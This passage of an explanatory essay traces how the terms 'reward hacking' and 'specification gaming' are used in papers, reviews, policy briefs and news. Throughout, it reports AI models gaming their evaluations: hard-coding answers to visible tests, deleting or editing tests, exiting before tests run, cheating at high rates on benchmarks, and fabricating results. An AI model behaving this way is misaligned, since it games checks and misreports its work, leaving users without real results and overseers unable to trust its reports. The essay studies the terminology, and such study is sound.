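Byrnes's first point and Nishimura-Gasparian's thought experiment both support DeepMind's term, "specification gaming", for cases in the second row, where a model exploits an objective but training plays no part. Turner's objection also supports it, since the term describes a lookup table without suggesting that the model wants reward. "Specification gaming" is therefore the more accurate of the two older names for a benchmark result, provided that the tests or the scoring program count as the specification.

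Harry's case counts against both. People could stretch "specification" to include the tests he wanted to keep, but a deleted test doesn't pass, and he never asked for a score. Harry would probably just say the model cheated. "Task gaming" covers his case only because its definition includes cheating, so it leaves open what counts as cheating.

The distinction between misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming is also an objection to both older names, because people use each of them both for a fault in training and for a behaviour that may have other causes. When the reward is known to be the cause, however, "reward hacking" is the more informative name. OpenAI's training rewarded code that exited before the tests had run, and a developer who wants to stop this needs to know that the reward was at fault. "Specification gaming" would also be correct, but it could equally mean that the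 fault was in the wording of the task.

Arike's version of "specification gaming" is broader than "reward hacking" largely because he restricts "reward hacking" to reinforcement learning. Byrnes calls that restriction traditional, but Amodei and colleagues did not include it in their 2016 definition. Under Nishimura-Gasparian's earlier definition, which refers to a proxy and a goal, the two terms cover the same cases. The claim that DeepMind's term was broader therefore depends heavily on restricting "reward hacking" to reinforcement learning.

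## How widely each term is used

No published study seems to have counted how often research papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" each year. The existing counts measure something else, so the claim that one name displaced the other has no figures to support it.

### Counts of papers

The closest thing to a count predates coding agents. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas of the field. Papers counted toward the area they called "reward hacking" if they contained "AI" and at least one of four phrases: "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming". They adjusted their Scopus queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

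"Specification gaming" is not one of the four phrases, although Krakovna's list was almost two years old when the researchers collected the data in January 2020. The study therefore doesn't measure how often authors used her term. The omission is mild evidence that it wasn't yet the obvious name, since the researchers were collecting synonyms for this problem.

In early 2020, at least one group used DeepMind's word "specification" for a general category of technical safety research and the 2016 term "reward hacking" for a problem within it. The group followed a DeepMind post in dividing the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

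Juric and colleagues describe reward hacking as a low-volume, emerging topic. They give its yearly totals only as a line on a chart, with all four search phrases combined. They warn that much safety research appears in preprints and blogs, which is where "specification gaming" started. Because they searched all fields, a paper might count only because it cited something with one of the phrases in its title.

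Citations would distort a new count in the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites DeepMind's post on specification gaming and the paper by Skalse and colleagues under its "reward gaming" title. A full-text search would therefore find all three terms in the 2026 paper, although its own term is plainly "reward hacking".

The growth of the field would also distort a count. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 138 reinforcement learning papers at five conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025. If a constant share of those papers had mentioned "reward hacking", the number mentioning it would have grown about 8.7-fold without anyone switching from "specification gaming".

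The mix of safety research has also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. A term that was popular in one of these areas could therefore become more or less common overall even if no author changed their vocabulary.

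*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents a word cloud of titles and abstracts, with words reduced to a standard form and sized by a score that favours distinctive terms. This is a reasonable way to show what a field is about, but it doesn't show how often a two-word name such as "reward hacking" appears.

### Reviews, reference works and teaching

Without a count, the next best evidence is the headings people choose when they group other people's work. In 2026 they often chose "reward hacking", even for research that uses the other name. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a section called "Reward hacking" that covers Palisade Research's chess paper and Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, both of which use "specification gaming". The review rates their evidence as a weak positive signal and warns that the two papers measure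 "related but distinct phenomena".

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reverses the usual hierarchy by treating "specification gaming" as the narrower term. It uses "reward hacking" for any exploitation of gaps in an evaluation system and lists specification gaming among the forms that persist in the best models, along with sycophancy, padded answers and formatting tricks.

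*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by a group at Fudan University, is similarly broad. It covers made-up reasoning, manipulating AI judges' biases, and tampering with the interfaces of the system a model runs in. MIRI's September report also classifies DeepMind's examples as reward hacking. In the body of the report, "specification gaming" appears only in the title of the post it cites.

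Some works use other terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a section headed "Reward hacking and specification gaming", but it defines only "reward hacking" and uses "specification gaming" for DeepMind's catalogue of examples. *CheatBench* (2026), a test from the Center for AI Safety, has "Reward Gaming" in its subtitle, the name that Leike and colleagues used in 2017.

The Alignment Forum's short definition begins "Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming". It limits the term to AI trained with reinforcement learning and describes the behaviour as achieving the "literal, formal specification of an objective" without the intended outcome. The definition puts the 2016 name, "reward hacking", first, but its wording is very close to DeepMind's 2020 definition of "specification gaming". Other online reference works use almost the same sentence, so they shouldn't count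 as separate evidence.

Students may meet several names at once. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson titled his spring 2026 lecture *Reward Hacking* for an AI course at the University of Illinois. One slide lists "specification gaming" and "clever Hans" as other terms. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The lecture uses DeepMind's Lego blocks as an example of reward hacking. The slide on the chess paper, which has "specification gaming" in its title, is headed "Can an AI cheat?"

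The lecture shows that someone can teach DeepMind's examples in detail and mention DeepMind's term, "specification gaming", only as a synonym. One lecture is weak evidence of what universities teach in general.

### Policy texts

At least one policy brief uses "specification gaming" in its main text and never "reward hacking". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the brief, by Rudner and Toner (2021), for policymakers in December 2021. It is the paper on specification in the series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which covers robustness and assurance in separate papers, so the term was a natural choice.

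Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy built into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. For `count_clashes`, the ideal specification is a function that counts the clashes in any list of bookings, the design specification is the 10 visible tests, and the revealed specification is a lookup table. These terms describe the case well without using the word "reward".

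But in the brief, specification gaming is only one kind of specification problem. Rudner and Toner call it "a particular failure mode", in which an algorithm achieves the objective it was given by means unrelated to what the operator wanted. Their examples include the CoastRunners boat and a dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid its litter and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

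The brief uses "misspecification" for less obvious failures, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's". The tool learned this from the résumés of people Amazon had hired before. The brief's broad term is "specification problem", and people who remember "specification gaming" as the name for everything that can go wrong with an objective may be thinking of this broader category.

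Rudner and Toner used "specification gaming" in 2021, and a few years later NIST's page on "cheating" in evaluations introduced the problem in training as "reward hacking". This difference doesn't necessarily show a change in official vocabulary, because the documents come from different organisations, and Rudner and Toner were explaining how designers state objectives, while NIST was explaining why a test result might be invalid.

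### News reports

Early press coverage of DeepMind's term drew directly on Krakovna's list. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) appeared seven months after the list, put "specification gaming" in quotation marks and attributed the name to her. Two of the article's examples involve no agent collecting reward. A system meant to recognise poisonous mushrooms had learned that the training pictures alternated between toxic and edible ones. A system for assessing skin cancer treated lesions as more likely to be malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

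The second example is almost the same mistake as one MIRI describes, in which models given chest X-rays recognised the hospital instead of the disease. Hackaday's 2018 article covers its example under "specification gaming", and MIRI's 2026 report covers the X-ray example under "reward hacking", so people have evidently applied both terms to ordinary classifiers.

By late 2025 "reward hacking", the older name, had reached general readers. Fox News' *When AI cheats* explains Anthropic's study of emergent misalignment to consumers and has the term in its headline. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to much more coverage, in which reporters used different terms. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) quoted someone who used "reward hacking" for models that take the easiest route despite their rules, for example by fabricating research results. A second Fortune (2026) article on 28 July called the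 attack a more extreme version of the same behaviour. Between those dates, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) described models "finding ways to cheat evaluations".

NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, from August, uses "cheating" for what the models did in AISI's tests and "reward hacking" for what happens when training rewards the cheating. It distinguishes the two terms more clearly than most of the system cards do.

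DeepMind's term still appeared in the press. On 19 September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame published *Quando a IA trapaceia*, an article about an agent that edits its tests instead of fixing a program. The article calls that behaviour "reward hacking" and says that Google DeepMind calls the wider phenomenon "specification gaming", so neither term replaces the other there.

Reports on *CheatBench* give a little evidence of how far journalists repeat the name they are given. The Center for AI Safety set tasks in ten categories, planted a ready-made answer in each, and did not expressly forbid models to use it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that attempted cheating ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, and keeps "reward gaming" in English. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* also quotes the English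 phrase, but explains it with Ukrainian words that mean "hacking of the reward". The writer may have already known "reward hacking" or found the phrase easier to translate that way.

Another recent article, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, covers a tracker from the security company Gray Swan. The article reports rates between 0.8% and 62.8% for behaviour "known as reward hacking", and later calls what the tracker measures "goal hacking". These figures are barely comparable with those from *CheatBench*, since the tests and many of the models are different, but a newspaper reader who saw both could easily take them for measurements of the same thing.

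These articles are far too few to show which name is most common in the press. Journalists also mostly use the vocabulary of the organisation they are covering. Fox News was reporting on a study by Anthropic, which uses "reward hacking", and NDTV took "cheating" from AISI.

### Verbs, nouns and rates

The two names differ more clearly in how writers use them as other parts of speech. In June 2025, METR was already using the older name as a verb in its prompt "Please do not reward hack", and assumed that a model would understand it. In a report on its work in February and March 2026, quoted by MIRI, METR wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 "attempted to reward hack" in about 80% of its attempts at some tasks. METR was therefore still using the name in 2026, although its other reports that year mostly use "cheating". MIRI also uses the past tense, writing that the X-ray models "reward hacked".

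Trade journalists use the verb too. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, writes that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet "reward-hack". His article is about researchers whose agent scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. One of the researchers has built a "hackability scanner" for benchmarks, a name that describes a property of the test rather than the model. Skalse and colleagues had already called reward functions "hackable" and "unhackable" in 2022.

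Writers also use the term as a countable noun. By April 2025, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* described individual "reward hacks". The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* says that blocking "every reward hack" is difficult.

"Specification gaming" doesn't have the related forms that "reward hacking" has in these sources, and none of the sources uses "to specification game" as a verb. The table compares how writers expressed the same ideas with each term.

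| What the writer needs | With "reward hacking" | With "specification gaming" |
|---|---|---|
| A verb | "reward-hack" (Buntz, April 2026) | "'game' whatever specification they were given" (Rudner and Toner, December 2021) |
| A word for one case | "every reward hack" (The Decoder) | "specification gaming incidents" (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, May 2026) |
| A measurement | "hack rate" (Anthropic, May 2025); "reward hacking rates" (Gabor and colleagues, November 2025) | "specification gaming propensities" (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, May 2026) |
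| An adjective for the task | "reward-hackable environments" (a dataset title cited in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, June 2026) | None in these sources |

The phrases in the right-hand column are acceptable English. "The model gamed the specification" is arguably a better sentence than "the model reward hacked", but it's longer and needs an object, so a writer has to decide what the specification was. "A specification game" would be worse, because it sounds like something people play. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues avoid this problem by borrowing "hack" for individual actions.

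It is unclear whether "reward hacking" spread because it was shorter and easier to inflect. It has four syllables, while "specification gaming" has seven, and in most languages frequently used words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. But the law describes single words across a whole vocabulary, not a choice between two technical phrases, and the cause can run the other way, because speakers shorten what they say often. The verb "reward hack" may also be a result of the name's popularity, since almost all the dated examples of it here are from 2025 or 2026, when the developers were already using the name.

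Bibliometric research doesn't settle this either. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that topics within reinforcement learning replace one another over time, but it tracks subjects, so one name for a subject could replace another without changing its counts.

The term "reward gaming" is a problem for any explanation based on length. Like "reward hacking", it has four syllables and begins with "reward", and DeepMind's researchers were using it in 2017, but it remained less common in the papers, cards and articles discussed here.
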